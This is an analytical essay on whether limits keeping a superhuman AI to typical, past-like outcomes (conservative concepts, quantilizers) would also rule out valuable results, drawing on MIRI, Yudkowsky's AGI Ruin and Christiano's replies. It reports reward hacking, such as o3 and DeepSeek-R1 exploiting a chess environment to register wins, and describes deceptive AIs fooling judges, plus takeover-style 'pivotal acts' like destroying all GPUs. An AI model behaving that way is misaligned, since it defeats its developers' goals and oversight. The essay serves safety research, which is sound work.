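# Whether the valuable results of superhuman AI must be unlike past data

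## Limits that keep an AI to typical outcomes, and the objection to them

Some proposals for making a powerful AI system safer would let it produce only outcomes like those people have produced and accepted in the past. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, worked out several versions in the mid-2010s. Some restrict what the system may make, some restrict how it may make it, and one has the system choose partly at random among things a person might plausibly do.

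The standing objection is that people build superhuman AI to get things they don't already have. If a cure for cancer is as unlike the past as a catastrophe is, then a limit that rules out the catastrophe also rules out the cure, and the benefit lost is about as large as the harm avoided.

### Why anyone would want such a limit

Developers cannot give an AI system their intentions directly, so they give it a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what they want, which the system uses to rank the candidates it considers. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the score never matches the intention exactly, because human preferences are vague, shift with context and leave edge cases unstated, whereas a training algorithm needs an explicit function. Developers of language models often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions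 as the score. That model is also an approximation, so a gap remains between the score and what the developers want.

The gap can appear in ordinary systems. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent that earned points at checkpoints learned to loop endlessly and collect them instead of finishing the race. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models were told to beat a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 often registered a win by exploiting flaws in the chess environment, after inferring that the opponent was too strong to beat legally. Such results are exploits, meaning outcomes that have a high proxy score but that the people who set the score would reject. Exploits can be much worse than these. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an AI assigned to cure cancer that lowers cancer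 rates by raising the rate of another terminal illness.

Ambiguous instructions alone would produce occasional exploits, but the deeper worry is that strong optimization produces them systematically. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in a remark quoted by Taylor et al. (2016) in a research agenda for MIRI. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it often sets the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

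The usual illustration is a suggestion by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space within its reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment, explains that the score depends on the number of faces and not their size, so the smallest possible faces give the highest score. Maximizing the score always leads to an extreme, whereas picking at random among all the things that pass for smiling faces might or might not produce an odd one.

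Forbidding an extreme solution does not obviously help, because the highest-scoring option left may be another extreme solution. Arbital illustrates this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. An AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its score rises with every bucket. Its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds machines to do the carrying. If they instead change the score to 1 for four or more buckets and 0 for anything less, the AI still builds helpers and keeps pouring, because that raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%.

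This general pattern is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Recent mathematical work makes this more precise by splitting the proxy score M into the true goal G and an error ξ = M − G. A candidate with a very high M has a high G, a high ξ or some of each, and the mix among the top scorers depends on how common extreme values of G and ξ are. If extreme values of G are more common, selecting harder on M keeps finding better candidates. As extreme values of ξ become more common relative to those of G, more of the top scorers have scores that are mostly error. The correlation between M and G among them falls to zero or, in the worst case, turns negative, at which point further selection makes the true outcome worse.

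Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues nonetheless regard the worst case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves so many dimensions unconstrained. This is an empirical judgement, and it would be hard to check because nobody can write down the goal whose tails would need to be measured. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, and suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

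A typicality limit restricts an AI's results to the ordinary range of cases. It is meant to avoid what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls extremal Goodhart. A proxy may track the goal well across that range, but strong optimization pushes the system into a region where the relation no longer holds. There may be little warning, because a weaker system never leaves the ordinary range and seems to work fine.

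### Comparing a candidate with the past

Any such limit needs a reference distribution and a typicality threshold. The **reference distribution** is the collection of past outcomes or behaviours, with their frequencies, used to judge a new candidate. The **typicality threshold** is how similar a candidate must be to the reference distribution before the system may go ahead with it. Tightening the threshold means requiring more similarity.

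A candidate is **atypical** if its likeness to past data, under a stated measure, falls below the threshold. It is **novel** if it does not appear in the past data, whether or not it is atypical. For example, tomorrow's loaf from the corner bakery is novel but very typical. A threshold may not exclude every exploit, and the room it leaves for them is the **exploitable margin**.

*When to use quantilization* offers one reason to keep an AI close to past human behaviour. People who write a proxy score may forget some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make. If so, the failures missing from the score are rare in human behaviour, and a system that stays close to that behaviour will seldom run into them.

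### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone has a class of whole numbers in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* compares four of the many rules that fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it admits | New numbers it admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | −1, 9<sup>999</sup> and so on |
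| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Seven | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four | None |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule will choose the odd numbers, and so will accept 9<sup>999</sup>, which is odd but otherwise nothing like 3 or 19. The bare list has the opposite fault, because it admits nothing new. A **conservative concept** is a simple rule that covers the approved examples while admitting as little else as possible. The two middle rules both fit this definition, though the primes rule is slightly more complicated and admits fewer numbers. Both admit 11, which is not an approved example. Only the primes rule excludes 15, so whether a candidate counts as typical can depend on which conservative rule one picks.

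The burrito problem applies the idea to physical things. An AI must make a real burrito that is safe to eat, after its teachers have shown it five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude poison unless one of the other objects was poisonous. If the teachers add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the second group, the AI may still accept one laced with ricin. If they then add ricin, it may still accept radioactive iodine-131, so with this approach the teachers have to think of every poison.

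A conservative concept relies on the approved examples for much of that work. None of the five good burritos contained any poison, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude even poisons nobody thought of. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't an exact copy of one of the first five. It must also apply to the burrito itself rather than its camera image, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

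Taylor et al. illustrated the same balance with screwdrivers. An AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should make a fairly average screwdriver, not a tiny one that happens to be cheaper. But if its concept is too narrow, it may conclude that it cannot make any new screwdriver, because it cannot duplicate the originals to the precision of the scans. The ordinary machine-learning approach is to train a classifier and then search for the object it labels "screwdriver" with most confidence, but this tends to find the strange edge cases that a conservative concept is meant to avoid. Taylor et al. said they did not know what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural kind.

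Conservative planning applies the same test to the means. Other things being equal, a conservative planner would make the burrito in the usual way, by buying the ingredients at a shop and cooking them, rather than build a nanomachine to assemble it. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches human players run around inside a computer game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. The AI can fly, but it plans to stay on the ground, as the players did.

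Arbital presents the limit as a backstop for other safety measures and stresses that it is not meant to cripple the AI. If one of those measures has a loophole, and the AI's best plan is to convert all matter within reach into pink-painted cars, then a step such as taking stars apart for material is unlikely to count as conservative and should not happen automatically. If an atypical plan looks better in other respects, the AI could also flag the unusual step and ask a person to approve it.

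An acknowledged weakness is that even a simple and conservative concept may contain some dangerous instances, and a strong optimizer working inside the boundary will tend to find them. Narrowing this exploitable margin means tightening the threshold further.

### The quantilizer

Taylor (2015), in *Quantilizers*, proposed another way to keep an AI close to past data. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the candidates in a reference distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q. A larger q is a tighter limit. At q = 1 the agent samples from the whole reference distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like an agent that maximizes the proxy score.

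The reference distribution might, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. MIRI describes the resulting agent as something like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it. A quantilizer makes bizarre actions improbable without ruling them out, and Taylor proved an upper bound on the expected harm that depends only on q and on how harmful the reference distribution is.

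### The objection in five premises

All of these designs hold a system near what people already do. The objection starts from that fact.

1. What is worth wanting from a superhuman AI is what people have not managed to produce.
2. The reference distribution consists of what people have produced.
3. So the valuable outcomes are atypical.
4. A typicality threshold tight enough to exclude exploits excludes the valuable outcomes too.
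5. Loosening the threshold readmits both at about the same rate.

Premise 1 is about outcomes such as a cure for cancer, or what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Premises 1 and 2 establish that such outcomes are novel. Premise 3 requires the further assumption that what people have never produced is also unlike what they have produced, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

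The cancer case also illustrates premises 4 and 5. Nobody has rid the world of cancer or lowered its rate by spreading a different fatal disease. If both outcomes are equally far from past medicine, no threshold can allow one and rule out the other. Proponents of quantilizers concede part of this. MIRI notes that agents that look for good strategies rather than the very best are less likely to find extraordinary ones, "thereby reducing both the benefits and the risks" of superhuman systems. Demski and Garrabrant describe the choice of how hard to optimize as a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance while raising risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once. Sudden failure is not quite the even exchange of benefit and risk in premise 5, but it is hardly more reassuring. Taylor, however, suggested that a quantilizer with a low impact in some restricted domain might gain a disproportionate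 share of the benefits, in which case premise 5 would be false of that design.

A related objection is that quantilizers would be uncompetitive. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes a lot of resources and gives little more optimization than sampling directly from a generative model, so a developer would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer. Accepting this argument doesn't require believing that the usefulness lost matches the danger avoided.

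According to premises 1 to 3, valuable outcomes are atypical, and according to premises 4 and 5, usefulness and danger fall together as the threshold tightens. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 100 for likeness to the past, and only those scoring at least 60 are allowed. If the cures all score about 40 and the exploits all score below 10, the cures are atypical, as in premise 3, but lowering the threshold to 20 would admit every cure and no exploit. If cures and exploits are instead both spread evenly between 60 and 100, the cures are typical and premise 3 is false, but raising the threshold to 80 would remove half of each.

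## The case that outcomes worth having lie outside past data

Yudkowsky thinks it would be fatal to settle for less from AI, though someone could reasonably give up on a cure for cancer and accept slightly better drugs from a system that never does anything strange. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he published in 2022, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do, will kill everyone. Several of these reasons concern what the first AGI would have to accomplish, and they make the most forceful case that an AI's valuable results must be very different from anything people have done before.

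His standard of safety is low. He would accept a system that carried out the necessary task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also grants that researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he demands a particular kind of usefulness, and he wants it soon.

### Why a modest AI would not be enough

The argument starts from competition between developers. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, because progress in chips and algorithms would let weaker ones catch up. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both would remove the danger.

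A developer therefore cannot solve the problem just by building a weak system. People often suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe, and Yudkowsky's most common answer is that this "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". (Facebook AI Research was a lab at what is now Meta.) He points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from building an AGI.

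He thinks the first developers need a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. An AI would have to build tiny machines and send them to find every GPU in the world, so its makers would have to trust it with nanotechnology in a complicated, open environment.

Yudkowsky tests safety proposals by asking how they would help with a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many either rule out a system that powerful or no longer look easy. A typicality limit seems to rule out the act itself, since nothing in the record of accepted outcomes resembles the destruction of every GPU.

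Yudkowsky rejects the obvious way around this, which is a weak pivotal act, something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he writes. He argues that people can't stop their rivals unaided, because the rivals are about as capable as they are and would resist. They therefore need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out for themselves, and such an AI isn't weak. He thinks it would be "cool" to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, but that the other laboratories would carry on as before.

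### Why practice and checking fall short

Yudkowsky argues that training cannot keep a powerful AI to familiar tasks, because current methods build skill through enormous numbers of attempts at tasks that are easy to repeat. Nobody could make a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, and a laboratory that failed to burn all GPUs wouldn't get a thousand more tries, because people would notice. The AI's skill must therefore carry over from safe, easily repeated tasks to a very different one, and its good behaviour must carry over just as far.

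Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered the list a week later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects the first AI systems that transform the world to carry out impressive technical projects by training on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, then combining those abilities in large collaborations that at first include many people. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more capable, so there need not be a single leap from safe to dangerous conditions. If he is right, each part of a project might be close to what the system has practised, even though the project as a whole is new. Yudkowsky's argument would then give less support than it seems to for the claim that the AI's individual actions must be unusual.

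Arbital suggested that an AI under a typicality limit could let valuable exceptions through by flagging unusual steps for a person to approve. But Yudkowsky thinks people could fully check a plan only if they could nearly have made it themselves. He argues that if people cannot perform the pivotal act today, the AI's plan must rely on something they don't know, at the very least that these actions lead to the result they want. They therefore cannot work out all of the plan's other effects from their own knowledge. Elsewhere on the list, he imagines showing someone from the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. The design depends on physical laws that person has never heard of, so studying it won't explain why the air comes out cold.

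Christiano calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field.

They may have different kinds of checking in mind. The thirteenth-century observer could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air, which would confirm that it works, but not that the refrigerant is harmless. Drug trials can show that a medicine works even when nobody fully understands its mechanism, and they also test for harm. A worldwide act that can happen only once can't be tested first, so Yudkowsky's point seems much stronger for pivotal acts than for a cancer drug.

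### Asking for the unlikely while permitting only the likely

The objection applies directly to quantilizers. Because a quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring actions, it will occasionally pick one of the very highest, where exploits may be most common. It might seem sensible to exclude the top of the distribution as well, either by choosing only between the 90th and 99th percentiles or by always taking the action at the 99th percentile.

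An action at the 99th percentile is good enough for stacking blocks, and if most of the disasters lie among actions at the 99.99th percentile, an agent that takes it will avoid them. Always taking the same action does give up the protection of randomness, because if that action is an exploit, the agent will choose it every time. The 99th percentile isn't good enough for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Someone performing at the 99th percentile of human ability doesn't cure cancer, so a developer who permits only likely actions rules out candidates that might have worked.

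An agent might still reach unprecedented outcomes if the limit applied to each step instead of the whole plan. Each action could be at the 99th percentile of human actions, yet a hundred of them in a row might produce a result nobody has achieved. If the steps were independent, a person would do that well a hundred times in a row with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>, so the whole plan would be extremely atypical even though no single step was. Limiting each step might still make the agent safer, but a safety guarantee for single actions would not automatically carry over to the whole series.

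*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the same reasoning to a language model trained on human writing. The developer's prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and the model writes out how that person would do it. One sample is about as capable as a randomly chosen good person. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the reference distribution.

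The developer can seek better results by prompting the model to portray an extremely capable person. This should bring out something like the best human performance, but it also raises the risk. For instance, the model might portray a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best one raises both performance and risk further. The best sample might come from a biologist more able than anyone now alive, or from an extremely capable one of the kind alive today, having the best insight of their life. It might also come from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, and ranking by score will favour its proposal if that scores highest.

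This is a good argument that both outcomes are rare, but it doesn't show that they are equally rare. If one human-like plan in a million solved the chemistry problem and one in a trillion led to a takeover, a developer could select quite strongly for plans that solve the problem before having to worry much about a takeover. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives no such frequencies. It also leaves open whether Taylor's low-impact design escapes the trade-off, because its author could not follow Taylor's argument that it does. One commenter on the piece expected the trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the human data were already unsafe.

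Yudkowsky also argues that a system that only imitates human writing probably can't become powerful, because words expose only the surface of human thought. To become powerful, it would have to contain something intelligent enough to figure people out, and then it would no longer really be imitating them. Christiano found this fairly plausible but far from obvious. After the previous five years of progress in language modelling, he put the odds closer to 50–50 that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrived.

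### An argument from a word and an argument from a task

The cancer and quantum chemistry examples depend mostly on what "superhuman" means. A result that people can't produce won't appear in a record of their past work. This would be true even if there were only one AI project, with no rivals to stop. Yudkowsky's evidence that AI can go beyond people includes AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go without studying human games. But this argument shows only that the result would be new, and a drug that no living chemist could design could still look much like existing drugs.

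The argument about rivals concerns one task, stopping rival AI projects. It would hold even if most superhuman science turned out to resemble past data, because such science, however useful, might not stop anybody. It also explains why Yudkowsky won't accept a partial benefit. An AI that falls just short of stopping rival projects would give everyone better medicine without preventing the disaster he expects from those projects.

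The two arguments support different parts of the objection to typicality limits:

| Premise of the objection | Meaning of "superhuman" | Task of stopping rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is worth wanting is what people have not managed to produce | Follows if only superhuman results are worth wanting | Supported, since people would otherwise stop their rivals now |
| The reference distribution consists of what people have produced | Assumed | Assumed |
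| The valuable outcomes are atypical | Not shown, because novelty is not enough | Supported for acts like burning all GPUs |
| A threshold that excludes exploits excludes the valuable outcomes | Not shown | Supported only if every pivotal act is at least as atypical as the exploits |
| Loosening the threshold readmits both at about the same rate | Not shown | Not shown |

*AGI Ruin* comes closest to supporting the last premise in a remark about cars. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to solve the problems people care about will also be able to solve problems they would rather it didn't, just as any method for driving red cars will also drive blue ones. That remark is about what a system is able to do, while a typicality limit restricts what it is allowed to do. Yudkowsky himself writes that a safe AGI would be able to kill everybody but would have a design that keeps it from doing so. A powerful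 system under a typicality limit would fit that description if the limit worked.

So even if no weak system could perform a pivotal act, a strong system might still perform a typical one. To rule that out, we would have to show that anything capable of stopping rival developers is unlike past outcomes. Burning all GPUs would be atypical, but one example can't show that all pivotal acts are atypical.

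### Whether a weak pivotal act could exist

The argument about rivals depends mostly on the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, which Yudkowsky states with great confidence. One complaint is that he infers this from a failed search. *AGI Ruin* says in one place that there are no such acts, and more cautiously in another that they "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". The people he means belong to a fairly small community and were trying to foresee what could be done with systems nobody had built. Their failure is some evidence that no weak pivotal act exists, but hardly enough to justify a flat denial.

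The better defence explains the failure. Stopping rival projects means getting past organizations with roughly the same staff, money and computers as one's own. An AI that could defeat their defences could presumably defeat its developer's too, so the developer could not rely on its weakness for safety. If an AI is too weak to threaten anyone, a committed group of people could probably do whatever it does, so anyone who could name a weak pivotal act would not need the AI.

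I find this much more persuasive than the failed search, but it assumes that the rivals have to lose a fight.

Some might be open to persuasion. Christiano suggests that aligned AI systems could convincingly demonstrate the danger. He thinks it would be historically unusual for ordinary policy influence to succeed in restricting powerful computers, but he considers this much more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch accepts that no weak pivotal act exists but proposes that many institutions bring about the change together.

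The defence also assumes that an AI's main contribution would be ideas beyond human reach, but it might instead be speed. Christiano thinks AI systems might understand the world less well than people do but think much faster. A group may know how to do something but be unable to finish it before a rival builds an AGI. A fast AI could help it finish in time, even if the AI were not especially brilliant. Such a system might still be unsafe, since speed is also useful for doing harm.

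Part of the dispute comes from how "pivotal act" is defined. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* draws attention to Arbital's deliberately narrow definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital excludes things that merely add to a large pool of other contributions. For example, a machine that could tell which mathematical statements have proofs would not count, even though it would advance mathematics, which can help with AI safety. An AI that copied human researchers into computers might count, because the copies could do decades or centuries of safety research that nobody would otherwise have time for.

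Most of what Christiano hopes for falls outside this definition. He wants AI systems to advance alignment research and to use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. He denies that any single act needs to be pivotal. If enough small contributions would make the world safe, Yudkowsky could be wrong that weak systems are useless even if he is right that no weak pivotal act exists.

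In the discussion beneath *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one commenter compares AI to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of defence and very little from a single heroic intervention. Another replies that AGI would be a new kind of event, so general lessons about complex systems may not apply, and that humanity will die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading. In a more moderate comment, someone grants that no single act may be necessary but points out that many helpful-sounding plans would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. Anyone who relies on small contributions should explain how they add up.

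Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research greatly before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, while Yudkowsky expects any system useful enough to matter to be dangerous already. Gradual progress would not by itself prove Christiano right, because the dangerous abilities could still come before the useful ones.

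## The case that a new outcome can still be typical

The objection to typicality limits depends on the inference that something is atypical if nobody has produced it. That inference is questionable because people constantly make things nobody has made before, and most of them are quite ordinary.

### A thousand flips of a biased coin

An outcome can be novel and improbable without being atypical. Suppose someone takes a coin with a 90% chance of landing heads and flips it 1,000 times. Any particular sequence of 900 heads and 100 tails has a probability of 0.9<sup>900</sup> × 0.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 2<sup>−469</sup>. If ten billion people had each completed a series of 1,000 flips every second since the Big Bang, they would have produced about 2<sup>92</sup> series, and the chance that any of them matched that sequence would be about 2<sup>−377</sup>. The next series anyone flips will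 therefore almost certainly be novel, but it will look unremarkable because, like most others, it will have about 900 heads.

A run of 1,000 heads has a probability of 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2<sup>−152</sup>, which makes it 2<sup>317</sup> times as probable as the mixed sequence. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Mixed results come up anyway because about 2<sup>464</sup> different sequences have exactly 900 heads and only one has 1,000.

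Information theory, the mathematics of compressing and transmitting messages, calls the unremarkable sequences the typical set. MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his textbook, defines it in terms of information. An outcome of probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, and the entropy H is the average number of bits per flip, which for this coin is 0.469. A sequence x of N flips belongs to the typical set if

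H − β < −(1/N) log<sub>2</sub> P(x) < H + β,

where β is a small tolerance. With MacKay's tolerance for 1,000 flips, 0.09, the set contains every sequence with between 872 and 928 heads, and a series of flips falls inside it more than 99% of the time. The run of 1,000 heads carries only 0.152 bits per flip, so it falls outside.

| Sequence of 1,000 flips | Probability | Novel? | Typical? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
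| 900 heads, the same sequence someone recorded yesterday | 2<sup>−469</sup> | No | Yes |
| 900 heads, in an order nobody has recorded | 2<sup>−469</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 heads | 2<sup>−152</sup> | Almost certainly | No |
| 500 heads | 2<sup>−1737</sup> | Almost certainly | No |

A probability cutoff therefore admits different sequences than a typicality test does. A cutoff low enough to admit the whole typical set also admits the run of 1,000 heads. At a cutoff of 2<sup>−200</sup>, only sequences with 15 tails or fewer pass, which excludes every ordinary sequence, and the chance of flipping one that passes is less than 1 in 2<sup>87</sup>. A developer who kept raising the cutoff to get more normal results would end up with less typical ones.

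A commenter on Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out that the most probable burritos under almost any distribution would be "small, cold, crystalline ones", because most of the information in a real burrito is in the disordered arrangement of its molecules.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes real cases among image generators. One model, trained on small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks, assigned a higher probability density to photographs of house numbers than to its training pictures, yet it never generated anything like a house number. Another model was trained on pictures of clothing. Of all the images researchers tested on it, an all-black one had the highest density, but the model never generated an all-black image.

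Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a two-sided test that flags a batch of images if their average information is well above or well below that of the training data. It detected foreign images in several cases where a density cutoff fails, though the results varied drastically between kinds of generator. The test cannot reliably detect images from a foreign source whose typical set lies inside the model's own, which becomes more likely as the model's entropy rises. A more varied reference distribution may therefore leave more room to exploit this weakness.

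Even a perfect typicality test could not distinguish useful sequences from harmful ones. The coin's typical set has more than 2<sup>464</sup> members, enough to assign a different one to every possible text of 58 characters. Fifty-eight characters are enough to write out the structure of many drugs, so under such a code, one typical sequence would describe a cure and another a nerve agent. Nobody would ever get either by flipping coins, but a system that could search the typical set could choose whichever scored higher.

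*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that solutions to hard problems in chemistry are improbable under a distribution of human work. The coin example does not refute this, because the argument is about base rates, meaning how often sampling would produce any solution at all. Low base rates are a problem for a design that samples from past behaviour. A design can avoid that problem by searching freely and then checking its results for typicality, but it gives up the protection that sampling provides.

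### Which features count

Whether a sequence is typical depends on which of its features are tested. A sequence of 900 heads followed by 100 tails also belongs to the coin's typical set, because the test depends only on the number of heads, though most people would think somebody had arranged it. A test that also counted switches between heads and tails would exclude it, since an ordinary series has about 180 switches and this one has only one.

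Better statistics would not remove the need to choose how to describe the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved this for continuous data. Suppose someone has a perfect model of people's heights and flags any height with a very low density. They would flag a man who is 2.2 metres tall. Now replace each height with its percentile rank. The ranks contain the same information, because anyone with the model can convert them back to heights. But the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they all have the same density, and the man can no longer be flagged for having a low one.

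Almost any continuous distribution has a reversible transformation of this kind, after which neither a density cutoff nor a typicality test can pick out any points. Le Lan and Dinh also showed how to build transformations that give each point any chosen density. They concluded that anyone detecting anomalies must state the assumptions that make some points anomalous.

Whether an outcome is typical also depends on the level of detail used to describe it. At the level of molecules, a sixth burrito differs everywhere from the first five, as any new burrito will. At the level of chemical elements, even a burrito full of botulinum toxin is typical, because like the others it is mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. The size of the unit being judged matters too, since a plan made entirely of typical steps can lead to an atypical result.

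In her post on learning from positive examples, Taylor tried to measure the departure from past data. Her system learns a distribution b from example burritos, then makes burritos from a different distribution f because it may not be able to make exact equivalents of the examples. The "bits of unnaturalness" of f are the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio f(x)/b(x) over all burritos x. If there are k bits, the expected harm from f is at most 2<sup>k</sup> times the expected harm from b. A system that made only one-in-a-million burritos would have about 20 bits. Taylor saw that a strict limit on these bits could leave the system unable to act, since every new method of making burritos produces ones that older methods were unlikely to produce. Most of those would be harmless, but the measure can't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

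Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) that a biased set of examples can make matters worse. In his admittedly contrived story, a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of radioactive carbon-14 in all food just before the AI studies its example burritos. By the time it starts cooking, the extra radiation has faded, so no ordinary burrito matches the examples. But some of the examples contained scraps of tin foil, from which the AI learned that the amount of metal can vary. It could therefore fill its burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportion of carbon-14 is right, and the resulting burritos would count as more natural than one from the shop.

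Armstrong later worked on concept extrapolation, which the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending a concept sensibly to different situations. In one example, an AI that has learned to recognize hot dogs sees a new combination of sausage and bread. A system that could do this well would treat carbon-14 as irrelevant to burritos and would not need past data to contain every acceptable variation.

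A new scientific result can be typical in some features and not in others. A new mathematical proof, for example, can have a conventional form and use only steps that mathematicians have used for centuries. Its correctness depends on those steps, because valid steps cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But we can't tell from the steps what people will do with the theorem. A proof that led to a fast method of factoring large numbers would threaten much of the world's encryption, even if its reasoning were familiar.

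A new drug may likewise be an ordinary small molecule with an unprecedented effect. Its weight and solubility may match those of hundreds of approved medicines, but these features have more to do with how the body absorbs a compound than with whether it is poisonous. Sarin, a nerve agent, is also a small molecule, and it is lighter than aspirin. The compound's effects on cells, organs and patients matter much more for safety. But if a drug stops a cancer that nothing has stopped before, at least that effect on patients is atypical. A useful limit would have to allow that effect while strictly limiting how atypical the others can be.

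Ordinary methods aren't always good, either. Arbital describes a conservative AI tasked with producing smiles. It would accept only smiles on real people experiencing pleasure, and would produce them only in familiar ways, so it might give people heroin but wouldn't invent new drugs. Arbital claims only that this would be closer to what its makers wanted than a universe of molecule-sized smiley faces.

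### Whether a good classifier would be enough

Christiano (2016) doubted that developers need conservative concepts. Commenting on the burrito problem, he suggested that an AI should consider many hypotheses about what people mean by "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing it can find.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this would keep the AI near its examples. If its teachers label fresh burritos as good and stale ones as bad, it might remove every trace of staleness and keep going until it made something further from stale than any real burrito. The hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh would restrain the AI, but he did not think the AI would obviously consider it. Or the AI might learn how people judge burritos and present them with a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain. He granted that trying to satisfy many hypotheses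 at once might turn out to be a form of conservatism.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, developers have only a set of examples and hope that the AI will generalize from them as intended. Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the second, they have a judge, which is a process they can run that will determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito. They can then reward the AI according to the judge's verdicts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a capable AI will learn it, because making definite burritos reliably earns rewards. Ordinary training would then produce cautious behaviour, with no special work on conservatism.

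Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI could neither take over nor fool with poisons unknown to the developers. Christiano replied that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI, the developers could check 1% of the burritos and use 50 times as much computing power on each check as the AI uses to make a burrito. Checking would then take half as much computing power as production. He thought a modest advantage was probably enough, but he wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

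In another discussion on Arbital, commenters suggested that a conservative concept is just what a classifier learns when it is penalized heavily for accepting bad things (false positives). One of them gave a formula that counts a false positive 100 times as heavily as a false negative. Yudkowsky replied that the training data might be ambiguous in ways the developers don't know about.

The burrito example supports him. When none of the bad examples contains poison, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos produces no false positives in training, so multiplying the penalty for false positives by 100 has no effect on it. Learning a conservative concept would still favour a narrower rule. Christiano's judge could supply the missing counterexamples only if it recognized the poison, and people's safety would then depend mainly on the judge.

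### What the right features would have to do

Someone who accepts the coin example could still defend the objection. If developers describe outcomes coarsely enough for new science to count as typical, exploits with the same coarse features will count as typical too. A limit on molecular weight would allow both the cancer drug and the nerve agent, and tightening it would be as likely to exclude one as the other.

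This is a good reply to proposals that use crude features, but it does not show that every set of features would fail the same way. The question is then whether some features separate the outcomes people want from the exploits. Those features would have to place valuable new outcomes close to accepted past ones and exploits far from them, even while a strong optimizer searched for an exploit that matched on every feature. Developers would also have to choose the features without having seen the exploits.

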